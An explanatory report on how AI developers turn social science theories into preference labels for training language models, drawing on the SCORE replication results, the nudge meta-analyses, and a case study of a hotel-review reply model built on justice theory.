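# Deriving AI Alignment Targets from Social Science Findings That May Not Replicate

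## Preference labels, social science theories and replication

Developers build a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad stages. They first train it to predict text in a very large body of writing. They then train it further toward an alignment target, which is what they intend the model to do or care about when it answers. They express this target as labels, scores or written principles. Often a label records which of two answers a person liked better.

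Some developers create preference labels without asking people to judge the answers. They take a theory from psychology, marketing, education or communication research, work out which answer would be better if the theory held, and train the model to prefer that answer. The model's behaviour then depends on the research behind the theory, and such research does not always replicate. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) retested findings from 164 papers, and about half held up.

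### How preference pairs train a model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which is marked as preferred over the other. The mark is only relative. As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a model can learn from the comparison even if both answers are right or both are wrong. Pairs became popular because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one or define "good" in a formula.

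Preference labels at first came from paid workers, who read two answers side by side and indicated which they preferred and by how much. An early scheme at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, offered eight grades of preference, but training used only which answer the worker preferred.

Another model can provide preference labels in place of people. In *Lecture 7* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert says that a human preference label costs one to ten dollars or more and a machine label less than a cent, and that AI feedback has become the default. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model compares answers using written principles.

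A simple rule can also produce preference labels. Suppose the prompt asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer can have a model write one poem with the rule about the letter g and one without it, then mark the first as preferred without anyone having to read either poem.

Lambert reports a rule of thumb from early debates about AI feedback that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while machine labels are biased but not very noisy. Noise matters less than it sounds, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many pairs. Systematic label error, where labels are repeatedly wrong in the same direction, does not cancel out, so the model learns it. The rule somewhat understates human bias, since human labellers also share biases, including a preference for long answers and for answers that agree with them.

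The older way to train on these pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer first trains a separate reward model to predict the labels, then adjusts the language model by trial and error until the reward model scores it highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train without the reward model or the trial and error. On models of up to six billion parameters, small by current standards, their method did as well as or better than RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding short dialogues. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable in training.

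Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. For each pair, the training program measures how much more or less likely the new model is than the reference to write each answer. It then adjusts the new model to widen the gap between those two changes in favor of the preferred answer, taking larger steps on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. The developer chooses a setting that limits how far the model drifts from the reference.

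Rafailov and colleagues wrote throughout about human preferences, but their procedure can use preference labels from any source. Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a less preferred answer. It doesn't include who chose the preferred answer, why, or how confident they were. Training therefore doesn't distinguish a pair on which a thousand customers agreed from a pair that a developer derived from one shaky study.

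### A theory in place of a labeller

In an invented case, a customer writes to a parcel company that a delivery came nine days late and that nobody ever answered the helpline. The company drafts two replies. One explains that a depot had closed and how to claim a refund, and gives a direct phone number. The other apologises at length, thanks the customer for their patience and acknowledges how upsetting the wait must have been.

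The company's developer turns to research on complaints instead of asking customers which draft they prefer. The developer finds justice theory, which sorts complaints by whether the customer perceives unfairness in the outcome, the procedure, or how staff treated them. Suppose a published study reports that factual replies suit complaints about procedure, and emotional replies suit complaints about personal treatment. Late parcels and dead helplines are matters of procedure, so the developer marks the explanation as preferred and the apology as less preferred. This is a theory-derived label, and a program could attach one to fifty thousand complaints overnight.

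Wang and Ge (2026), in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, did something close to this for replies to hotel reviews. They did so because their records held only one hotel reply per review, which left no second reply to compare it with. They treated the manager's reply as the preferred answer and used theory to decide what a worse one would look like.

### Description, cause and norm

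The parcel label looks like one judgement, but it rests on claims of different kinds.

The claim that complaints fall into types according to outcome, procedure and treatment is descriptive, as are theories that human values or personalities come in a certain number of types. There is also a causal claim, that a factual reply to a complaint about procedure satisfies the customer more than an emotional one. Behind both claims is the norm that companies ought to treat customers fairly, and the developer assumes that a customer's satisfaction is a good sign of fair treatment.

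Replication means testing a published claim again on data that the original study did not use, and it suits the causal claim best. A researcher can recruit new customers, assign the two kinds of reply at random and measure satisfaction. Researchers can also test descriptions, though more loosely, by checking whether independent readers sort a new batch of complaints the same way or whether questionnaire answers from another country cluster into the same types. A typology may pass all these checks and still not help anyone choose between two replies.

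New data could not refute the norm, though it can show whether customers experience a given reply as fair. Whether a norm can serve as a target without a causal theory to support it is a separate question.

A developer who uses the label relies on all of these. If the program misclassifies the complaint, the label may well be wrong even if the theory is good. If the causal claim is false, the sorting of complaints can still be correct, but it gives no reason to favour the explanation over the apology. Even if the causal claim is true, the label could be wrong if the customer most needed correct information about the refund and the more satisfying reply gave the wrong information.

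### Terms for testing a finding

The parcel case can also carry the statistical vocabulary. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size as a correlation, *r* | How closely two quantities move together, from −1 to 1. Its square gives the share of variation they have in common. | The amount of explanation in a reply correlates with satisfaction at *r* = 0.10, so the two share 1% of their variation. |
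| Effect size as a standardized mean difference, *d* | The gap between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. | Explanations score 0.4 points higher than apologies on a scale with a standard deviation of 2 points, so *d* = 0.2. |
| Reproduction | The same analysis on the same data. | A second analyst reruns the original code on the original survey file and again gets *d* = 0.2. |
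| Replication | The same question, with data that the original study did not use. | Another team sends both kinds of reply to new customers and surveys them. |
| Heterogeneity | Real variation of an effect across people, settings or materials, including changes of sign. | Explanations help with business customers (*d* = 0.3) and hurt with private ones (*d* = −0.3). |

The two measures of effect size can be converted into each other. With two groups of equal size, an *r* of 0.10 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.20. In the heterogeneity example, if the company has equal numbers of private and business customers, the average effect is zero, even though the choice of reply matters to both groups.

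The disciplines that meet in this subject have used "reproduction" and "replication" in opposite senses. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) describes the confusion. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society of computer scientists, used "replicability" for reusing an author's original materials and "reproducibility" for building new ones, the reverse of the usage in social science. Psychologists have not been consistent either. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that organises large retests, ran "Reproducibility Projects" that collected new data. The center's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) settled on the definitions in the table and added "robustness" for testing the same data with other reasonable analyses.

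If someone typed the satisfaction scores into the wrong column, a reproduction will return the same wrong number because it uses the same data, and only new data are likely to expose the error. The National Academies use a separate term, "generalizable", for results that hold in other contexts or populations. Generalizability is often what matters for an AI target, since the model's users are rarely the people in the original study.

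A true claim can fail to replicate for several reasons, according to Tyner and colleagues. Bad luck in sampling can hide a real effect, and the new team can make mistakes in carrying out the study. The new study also never copies the original exactly. They give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it today would have to decide whether to show participants Obama, the current president, or the leader of their own country. The right choice depends on which feature of the stimulus mattered, and the team may guess wrong. The effect may also depend on a condition that neither team has noticed, known as an unrecognized moderator.

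A successful replication is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two studies can share a flaw. If the factual replies in both parcel studies happened to be the ones that offered refunds, researchers would mistake the effect of the refunds for an effect of the explanation both times.

A defender of a theory can fairly appeal to an unrecognized moderator to explain a failed replication, but this is little help to a developer who has already turned the theory into labels. Suppose explanations work only while the customer is still waiting for the parcel. The original claim was then true of the people in the original study, but the labels are wrong for everyone whose parcel has arrived, all in the same direction. Labelling thousands of training pairs puts the theory into practice, and Tyner and colleagues think established replicability may matter more in policy and practice than in exploratory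 research. In exploratory research, they say, a low rate of successful replication may be an acceptable result of taking risks.

### Two early statements of the concern

The worry that AI systems might inherit unreliable findings from psychology is older than DPO. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) raised it in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, a short commentary about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They started from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that a machine should begin uncertain about human values and learn them by observing people's choices. Sarma and Hay had suggested in an earlier article that neuroscience and psychology could inform the machine's initial guess. A better guess would let it learn from fewer examples and so do less harm while learning.

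If the science was wrong, though, the initial guess would be wrong too, and by 2017 large replication efforts had found very low success rates in several fields. Sarma and colleagues therefore called for researchers to identify the "linchpin results" on which whole bodies of work about human values rest, and to replicate those first. They suggested starting with the findings behind theories of emotion, where researchers disagreed about whether emotions are inherited programs or largely products of social inference. Scientists would nominate and debate studies on an open, wiki-style site. Sarma and colleagues conceded that replication suits only some of the relevant results, and they proposed workshops and special journal issues for disputes between whole frameworks. They ran no replications themselves and did not name an experiment to replicate first.

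In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, assumed that developers would learn human values by asking people many questions and training on the answers. They aimed at what people judge to be good rather than what might be objectively good, because nobody could yet train on the latter. But people's judgements shift with the wording of the question, their knowledge and their biases. Whether the answers are good enough to train on is an empirical question, and Irving and Askell thought most machine learning researchers lacked the background to run the experiments.

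Their main example was debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue and a human judge picks the winner. Language models in 2019 could not hold such an argument, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play every part. They had already tried this informally. In one game, the debaters argued over whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, and the judge, who could not see it, could check one pixel from each side. The honest player usually won. Irving and Askell did not trust the result, because a judge could trip up a human liar by demanding many details quickly, and an AI might not stumble. In another trial, on theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar.

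Sarma and colleagues wanted to check social science findings and then build them into AI systems. Irving and Askell wanted to use social science methods to find out how far to trust the people answering the questions. Theory-derived labels are closer to the first approach, and they avoid the expense of collecting human answers, which the second accepts. Irving and Askell could not rule out needing tens of thousands of people for tens of millions of short interactions. At Lambert's prices, ten million labels would cost at least ten million dollars if people produced them and under a hundred thousand if a model did.

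## How often published findings hold up when retested

The largest recent body of evidence on how social science findings fare when retested comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a project that began in 2019 with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. According to The New York Times (2026), Adam Russell, then a manager at DARPA, imagined something like a credit score for scientific claims. Its members needed many claims with known outcomes to train and test machines that could produce such a score, so they retested hundreds themselves.

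### The design and results of SCORE

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports retests of published claims. The team started from a random sample of 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018, balanced by journal and year, and made 1,500 of them eligible for retesting. From each of the 1,500, they took at least one claim that the original paper reported as a positive result. This usually meant a statistically significant result (p < 0.05), which would occur by chance about one time in twenty if there were no effect.

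The team then looked for research groups to repeat the studies. The sample stopped being random at this stage because groups took on work they had the money, skills and equipment to do, and psychology's share of the papers rose from 24% to 35%. The groups retested 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. They used the original materials where they could and registered their plans in advance. Reviewers checked each plan first, including one of the original authors if any agreed to take part.

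The median sample size was 545 in the replications, compared with 206 in the original studies. If the original estimates had been right, the median replication would have had a 99.6% chance of detecting the effect (its statistical power).

Only 49.3% of papers replicated, meaning the new result was significant and had the same pattern as the old one. Another 40.4% gave no significant result, and 9.7% gave a significant result in the opposite direction. These reversals are a problem for anyone who makes labels, because a label based on a reversed finding marks the worse answer as preferred. Chance can't explain a reversal rate this high, since it would produce reversals in only about 2.5% of cases even if none of the effects existed.

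The median effect also shrank, from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10, or from about 6% of shared variation to about 1%. The new effect was smaller than the original in four out of five papers.

| Discipline | Papers | Replicated | Median *r*, original | Median *r*, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Education | 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
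| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Developers take most of the theories they turn into labels from business and psychology, which have similar replication rates in the table. Business includes marketing, the field that produces most research on complaints and advertising, but the headline figures do not separate marketing from management and organisational behaviour. Education has the highest rate, but that rate is based on only 13 papers, and differences as large as those in the table could easily arise by chance.

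### Why thirteen measures disagree

Tyner and colleagues also counted successes in twelve other ways, and the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. An invented example with SCORE's typical sample sizes shows how the choice of test can change the result. Suppose a study of 206 people reports r = 0.25, and a replication with 545 people finds r = 0.15. The replication's result is statistically significant and in the same direction, so it passes the usual test. But its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with its data, runs from about 0.07 to 0.23. The original 0.25 lies outside that range, so the replication fails the test that produced the 28.6% rate, which checks whether the two estimates agree.

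If the replication finds r = 0.05, the result is too close to zero to be significant. Pooling the two studies still gives a significant r of about 0.11, because the original estimate was high, so the claim counts as replicated. This test produced the 74.8% figure, and it is inherently generous because every original study had a positive result.

A preference label records which response is preferred, but not by how much. For a label designer, the closest measure of what they need to know is therefore whether a replication found a significant effect in the same direction. The lower figures are more relevant to a company that wants to predict how much happier its customers will be, because it also needs the original and replication estimates to agree in size.

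In *Evaluation of replication success* (September 2026), van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás examined how far to trust such verdicts. They assumed a range of true effect sizes, with sample sizes like those in SCORE, and calculated how often each measure of replication success would lead to the right conclusion if the original study had been significant. They found that one original study and one replication often do not provide enough information for a firm conclusion. The measures perform worst when the true effect is small or zero.

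Some of SCORE's failed replications probably failed to detect small effects that do exist. The replications were calculated to have 99.6% power, but that figure assumed that the original effect sizes were correct. If the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with the median sample of 556 people has only about a two-in-three chance of detecting it. When van Aert and colleagues combined each original with its replication and corrected for the selection of statistically significant originals, they could rule out a zero effect for 59% or 73% of claims, depending on the method. The most common estimate was a correlation of about 0.07.

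### Forecasting which claims will replicate

A developer who cannot wait for several large replications can reanalyse the original data, if they are available. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE members could find data for only 24% of the 600 papers they checked. For another 100 papers, at least five analysts each reanalysed the data in their own way, and 74% of the analyses led to the original conclusion. Agreement on reanalysis is only weak evidence that a claim will hold up in new data, because SCORE's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another.

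People can predict fairly well whether a finding will replicate. SCORE tried a prediction market, in which participants traded assets tied to a replication's outcome, and a method in which groups discussed each claim before giving estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares both sets of predictions with the results of 37 replications. The market classified 73% of the claims correctly and the discussion groups 68%. The New York Times reported that the experts were right about three-quarters of the time on a set of 132 replications. About half of all claims replicate, so always giving the same answer would be right about half the time.

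*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that SCORE's three AI systems did worse, and that none could tell claims that replicated from claims that did not. Later systems have improved on this. The Center for Open Science opened a public competition in 2025 and scored forecasts by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. No team beat 0.25 in the first round, but all 15 teams did in the second. The Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that 8 of 15 did in the third round, which used 41 claims about health behaviour.

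In that third round, 61% of the claims the models rated highest replicated, against 29% of those they rated lowest. The models also overestimated how often their top-rated claims would replicate. A developer could reasonably use such a score to decide which findings to check first, but not as a substitute for checking them.

### How the estimated effect of nudges shrank

SCORE retested most claims once. Research on nudges is large enough to show what happens to an average over hundreds of studies. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or changing the financial stakes much. Examples include sending a reminder, simplifying a form and telling people what their neighbours do.

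*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants and found an average effect of d = 0.43. It also found signs of publication bias. Researchers often don't submit disappointing results and journals often reject them, so the published record contains too many studies that overestimated the effect by chance. Small published studies overestimate it the most, because they reach significance only if their estimates are large.

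In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) tried to correct for this bias. Their method combines two kinds of model, giving most weight to the models that best predict the data. One kind estimates how much less likely a statistically insignificant result is to be published. The other checks whether less precise studies report larger effects, and estimates what a very precise study would find. The adjustment reduced the estimated average effect of nudging from 0.43 to 0.04.

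The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is stronger than this result. In the full data, the evidence was almost exactly balanced between a small average effect and none. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.11 and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one. They found strong evidence against an average effect only for some kinds of nudge, especially those that provide information.

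In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) reported that three other corrections gave averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08, but they were more troubled by how much the effects varied. If publication bias was severe, 95% of the effects would fall in a range extending a full standard deviation above and below an average of 0.08. Some nudges would then help a great deal and others would do considerable harm.

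All these corrections rest on assumptions about unpublished studies. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoided this problem by using the results of every trial, published or not, from two US "nudge units", teams that run behavioural trials for government agencies. The 126 trials that fitted the comparison covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals.

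The academic trials had a median of 484 people per nudge, compared with about 10,000 in the government trials. In the working-paper version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) estimated that an academic trial with no significant result had only about a one in ten chance of being published. In the published version, they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often dealt with people in person, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails.

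The working paper also reports that forecasters' median guess for the government trials was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure. Those who worked on nudges professionally guessed 1.95. DellaVigna and Linos suspect that the other forecasters knew the published studies and took them at face value. A developer who reads a few abstracts and then starts labelling does the same.

### What defenders of the research can say

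Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), who have exposed many unreliable findings, criticized the average of 0.43 by examining the studies behind it in *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on their blog Data Colada. One "food nudge" was serving cafeteria customers 50% more pasta, after which they ate more (d = 3.08). Barbara Rolls, who had run the study, told Simmons and colleagues that it had nothing to do with nudging. In another study, bedtime text messages had no overall effect on 46 teenagers. Mertens and colleagues had asked for the full results but received no reply, so their average included only the significant result for the 20 white participants.

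Simmons and colleagues think averaging such studies is pointless, with or without a correction. The corrected figure for nudges about money was zero, with no variation. That would mean that enrolling people in a type of car insurance by default has no effect on which type they end up with, which Simmons and colleagues find absurd. They say that some nudges plainly work and that the way to find out which is to read the studies. Szaszi and colleagues, who disagree with them about bias, also treat defaults as an exception. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) likewise points out that no average gives the effect of a specific nudge.

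This defence preserves the case for particular nudges but makes it harder to label by theory, because a theory should predict which cases will work. In *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and similar measures. After correcting for publication bias, they found a mean effect of 0.063 with a spread of 0.129. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 30% are negative.

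Nudges also show that an effect can be real even if the standard explanation for it is wrong. Nudges were thought to work on automatic thinking. But according to the review *Emotion Beyond Bias*, people are just as susceptible when they deliberate, and what matters is whether they already wanted the option. Nudges sometimes work, but a developer who used the old theory to decide when one would help could choose the wrong occasions.

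The most important defence of the original researchers whose work SCORE retested is regression to the mean. If researchers select results because they were positive, those results will look weaker on average when retested, even if everyone was honest and competent. SCORE retested only positive results, but this selection was mild because about 90% of all reported results in a subsample of 200 papers were significant. Most of the filtering had happened before publication. Regression to the mean may clear the original researchers of blame, but it doesn't help the label designer, who picks findings from the same filtered literature and so gets the same inflated estimates.

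Differences between the old and new studies must also account for some failures, even though the original authors had a chance to object to the plans. A good deal did hold up. The median correlation fell only from 0.13 to 0.10 when groups retested claims on existing datasets, compared with a fall from 0.28 to 0.11 when they collected new data. The effects in the government nudge trials are also real, though modest, and cost little to obtain. The Center for Open Science adds that journals have tightened their rules since 2018, so newer papers may do better.

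### A prior for a single published finding

Suppose the parcel company's developer has one marketing study, in which the amount of explanation in a reply correlates with satisfaction at r = 0.25. If the developer knows nothing else about the study, they should give it roughly an even chance of holding up in a large retest, and expect the retest to find a correlation of about 0.10.

The reanalysis by van Aert and colleagues gives more detailed estimates by effect size. For business claims, the average probabilities were about 31% for no effect, 49% for a correlation around 0.1, 19% for one around 0.3 and under 2% for one around 0.5. For psychology claims, they were about 30% each for zero, small and medium effects and 9% for large ones. These figures don't account for effects in the opposite direction. Given SCORE's 9.7%, the developer should assign that possibility a probability of perhaps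 10%.

Several independent replications or a very large original sample should considerably raise the estimated chance that a finding will hold up. The estimate should drop if the result appeared only in a subgroup or if knowledgeable people bet against it.

It should drop again to account for the change of setting, because SCORE's research groups tried to stay close to the original studies. The company's customers will read a machine's reply about their own late parcel, while the people in the original study may have rated replies to a made-up complaint.

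## Hotel review replies: labels built from justice theory

Hotels leave many online reviews unanswered because replying takes staff time, so Wang and Ge trained a language model to write the replies. They drew their data from a public collection of 500,000 TripAdvisor reviews with managers' replies, and had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, write a deliberately worse reply to each review. They based their definition of "worse" on two studies of how managers' replies affect a hotel's later ratings.

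### From a complaint to a preference pair

Wang and Ge sorted complaints using justice theory, which divides unfairness into three kinds, each with three grievances. Distributive unfairness concerns the outcome. Guests feel that they were treated worse than other guests, did not get what they deserved, or received service that did not meet their needs. Guests who perceive procedural unfairness complain that the hotel was slow to fix a problem, applied its policies rigidly, or was hard to reach. Those who perceive interactional unfairness complain that staff were rude, made little effort, or did not care.

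They described replies with a scheme from research on service recovery, the steps a company takes after a service has gone wrong. Four cues count as rational: explaining the problem, offering compensation, setting out the hotel's policies, and stressing the quality of the hotel or its staff. Four count as emotional: apologising, thanking guests for their custom, showing respect or empathy, and inviting further comments. Some of these labels are odd, since telling an angry guest that the staff are excellent counts as a rational cue.

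Suppose a guest writes this review: "Our flight was late and we reached the hotel at midnight. Nobody was at the desk and nobody answered the phone for forty minutes. The clerk said late arrivals lose their room and gave us a smaller one. She was perfectly polite about it."

GPT-4 answers nine yes-or-no questions about the review, one for each grievance in the theory. Here it should answer yes to the questions about slowness, rigid policies and difficulty finding staff, and to the one about the guest not getting what they deserved. The review therefore scores 3 for procedural unfairness, 1 for distributive and 0 for interactional. The rule compares the procedural and interactional scores. Because the procedural score is higher, the rule counts a reply as worse if it has more emotional cues than rational ones.

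GPT-4 often got this balance wrong when Wang and Ge asked for it directly, so they had a program choose the cues at random from the combinations that break the rule. For example, the program might draw one rational cue (praise for the staff) and three emotional ones (an apology, thanks and empathy). GPT-4 is then instructed to write a reply that includes these four cues and leaves out the other four. The reply might thank the guest for choosing the hotel, apologise for a distressing night, sympathise with tired travellers and mention the award-winning front-desk team.

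The manager's real reply becomes the preferred answer, whatever cues it contains. If the manager explained that the night clerk was dealing with a burst pipe and refunded the difference in price, the pair trains the model on the intended rule. But if the manager apologised, thanked the guest, sympathised and mentioned the pipe only in passing, both replies in the pair would have one rational cue and three emotional ones, and the model would still learn to prefer the manager's.

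Wang and Ge reasoned that managers work hard on their replies because replies affect revenue. They used Meta's Llama 2 to grade the replies for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, and dropped any that scored below 3 out of 5. They then took the 1,000 longest remaining replies to negative reviews, up to a limit of 400 words, and added 200 random replies to positive ones. A graduate student checked 100 of GPT-4's replies and found that they followed 97% of the instructions about cues. Wang and Ge report no such check on the managers' replies, so the number of preferred answers that follow the rule is unknown.

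Another step, which did not draw on justice theory, dealt with facts like the burst pipe, which appear in a manager's reply but not in the guest's review. A model that learns to imitate such replies also learns to invent details. Wang and Ge had GPT-4 extract these facts and put them in the prompt during training, so that the model would learn to use facts it had been given. In a check on 40 reviews, this cut the average number of invented facts per reply from 5.8 to 0.07, the clearest success in the paper.

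### The rule for praise, and reviews without a rule

A hotel can answer a positive review with a template that would fit any review or with a reply tailored to what the guest wrote. Which is better depends on whether the praise is factual ("the room was clean") or personal ("we had a relaxing weekend"), and on whether the review also includes criticism.

| Review | Reply marked as worse |
|---|---|
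| Complaint, more procedural than interactional | More emotional than rational cues |
| Complaint, more interactional than procedural | More rational than emotional cues |
| Complaint, equally procedural and interactional | Only emotional cues, or only rational cues |
| Complaint, distributive only | No pair |
| Factual praise | Tailored |
| Personal praise | Template |
| Factual praise with some criticism | Template |
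| Personal praise with some criticism | Tailored |
| Praise both factual and personal | No pair |

The reasoning behind the table is plausible. Guests may see a tailored reply to factual praise as self-promotion, and a template reply to warm personal praise as inattentive. Factual criticism calls for a specific reply, but vague criticism does not, because a manager who guesses at its meaning may draw attention to a problem other readers would have missed.

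Wang and Ge made no training pairs for purely distributive complaints, because the tests on them had been inconclusive, or for mixed praise, because replying to it had been associated with lower ratings afterwards. Leaving both out was right given this evidence. But the trained model still has to answer distributive complaints, and it does so with whatever habits it learned from other kinds of review.

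They were less careful with another finding. The rule for complaints comes from Ravichandran and Deng's *Effects of Managerial Response to Negative Reviews on Future Review Valence and Complaints* (2023). According to its abstract, replies with more rational cues "matter" when a review contains both distributive and interactional unfairness. If that means they help, as the context suggests, some of the labels contradict the study behind them. For example, suppose a hotel charged a guest twice and the clerk then insulted him. His review has a distributive complaint and an interactional one but no procedural one, so the rule marks a mainly rational reply as worse.

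### The two studies behind the rules

Ravichandran and Deng reported that replies with more rational than emotional cues raised later ratings when the complaint was procedural and lowered them when it was interactional. In an early version of the project, *Effects of Managerial Response to E-WOM on Consumer Attitude* (2015), Ravichandran, Deng and Huang described a dataset of 67,418 TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in Boston and Honolulu, written between 2001 and 2011. They planned to have online workers code half of the messages for complaints and cues, train a program to code the rest, and compare each hotel's average rating over the 30 days after a reply. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Negative Online Reviews Provide Strategic Opportunity for Companies* (2022) gives the same two cities and a matching number of reviews for the finished study.

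This was an observational study, in which managers chose their own replies. A manager who explains why the lift broke down has probably had it mended, so later guests' ratings may reflect the repair rather than the reply. Ravichandran and colleagues planned to control for guests' ratings of the room, service and cleanliness, which would remove part of this problem. But a manager who writes careful explanations may also run the hotel better in ways those ratings don't measure.

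The outcome also differs from Wang and Ge's target, which they describe as customers' preferences about which kind of reply better addresses a review. The study measured the ratings that *other* guests gave later. In the 2015 paper, Ravichandran and colleagues expected ratings to rise partly because unhappy guests would see that the manager was responsive and complain in person instead of posting a bad review. A hotel's average rating could then rise without any guest being more satisfied.

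Nor does the abstract give any effect sizes, only directions, which are all that Wang and Ge's labels needed.

The rule for praise comes from Deng and Ravichandran's *Managerial Response to Online Positive Reviews* (2023), whose abstract likewise gives the directions of effects but not their sizes. According to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Research Shows Even Positive Online Reviews are a Minefield for Firms* (2024), the study used ten years of TripAdvisor reviews from the same two cities, so it is not independent support for the general approach.

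The study's categories also changed before publication. In a conference paper, *Managerial Response to Online Compliments* (2016), Deng and Ravichandran planned to divide praise into altruistic and egoistic, according to whether the guest wrote to help others or for their own sake. The published study instead divided it into factual and personal, with and without criticism. Researchers often improve a scheme as they work, and the new one may well be better, but having more ways to sort the same reviews makes it easier to find a significant pattern by chance.

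Ravichandran was cautious about automation. He told Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute that bots should either send a template or flag the review for a response, and that senior executives should decide which. Wang and Ge used his findings to train a model that writes the tailored replies too.

### Other evidence on managers' replies

Other researchers disagree about whether replying raises ratings at all. Wu, Ye and Chu (2024), in *Soothing the unsatisfied or pleasing the satisfied?*, compared the same hotels' ratings on TripAdvisor, where managers can reply, and on Expedia, where they rarely do. A renovation or a better manager should raise ratings on both sites, so a change on TripAdvisor alone suggests that the replies caused it. Their data included 804,000 reviews, 393,000 replies and revenue figures from Texas.

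More replies to positive reviews raised ratings and revenue. More replies to negative reviews lowered both in the short run, though the effect later turned positive. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in Boston and Honolulu, where replying to complaints raised later ratings and replying to praise had little effect. In laboratory experiments by Wu and colleagues, dissatisfied customers became more willing to post a bad review when they saw a manager answering other complaints, while people who had not stayed at the hotel reacted well to the same replies.

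Chen, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Managing the Externality of Managerial Responses to Online Customer Reviews*, also compared matched hotels across two travel sites. They found that replies brought in more reviews but had no evident effect on ratings, and attributed this to how the site disclosed identities. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *The saturation effect in hotel managerial response*, analysed 2.1 million reviews of 4,888 hotels in Beijing and found that replies raised ratings at low-rated hotels. The benefit shrank as replies accumulated and was weaker among experienced customers.

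Replies may also affect how often people complain. Ravichandran and Deng found that rational cues in replies to procedural complaints reduced later complaints of the same kind. But *Tweeting responses to complaints on social media triggers new complaints* (INFORMS, 2017) describes a study in which answering complaints improved customers' relationship with a company and also led them to complain more, because they came to expect help.

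The advice on how to write a reply also conflicts. Wu and colleagues recommend customised replies to praise and standard replies to complaints, while Chen and colleagues recommend brief replies to praise and detailed ones to complaints. Lee and Park (2026), in *When and Why Managerial Responses Work*, found that personalised replies increased a review's usefulness to readers most when the review was negative, which fits Chen and colleagues' advice better. A 2025 conference abstract, *Customer Satisfaction as a Moderator*, describes the literature on the best strategy as inconsistent.

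For Wang and Ge, the conflict matters most when a review contains factual praise and no criticism. Most positive reviews in their data are of this kind, and their rule favours a template reply, whereas Wu and colleagues would write a specific one. Both could be right, since Wu and colleagues did not separate factual from personal praise, but that is harder to believe if factual praise is as common elsewhere as it is in Wang and Ge's data. Wu and colleagues also found that replies had less effect at hotels whose replies all read alike, and a model that answers most praise with a template will produce such replies.

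Experiments give the theory some support. In *Star power* (2018), a field experiment with 424 hotel customers, all three kinds of justice increased satisfaction after a service failure. In *Handling Negative Online Customer Reviews* (2014), with 259 respondents, replies that persuaded by argument worked best on people who had read a negative review. These results suggest that fairness matters to guests and explanations can help, but they do not establish that the best mixture of cues depends on whether the complaint is procedural or interactional, the claim Wang and Ge turned into labels.

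Other features of a complaint may matter more. An experiment on hotels' replies, *Examining the trade-off between compensation and promptness in eWOM-triggered service recovery*, found that compensation worked best after less severe failures, while a prompt reply worked best after more severe ones. Wang and Ge's rule doesn't depend on severity, so a guest with a cold breakfast and one with a flooded room can get the same label.

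### Results of the training

Wang and Ge trained a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, first to imitate the managers' replies and then to prefer them to GPT-4's worse ones. For the second step, they modified DPO by showing the model the pairs in order, starting with those it could most easily tell apart, and by adding a term to the training objective that loosened the usual limit on how far the model could drift from its starting point. They then evaluated how well the model's replies conformed to the theory, how closely they resembled managers' replies, and how human raters judged them.

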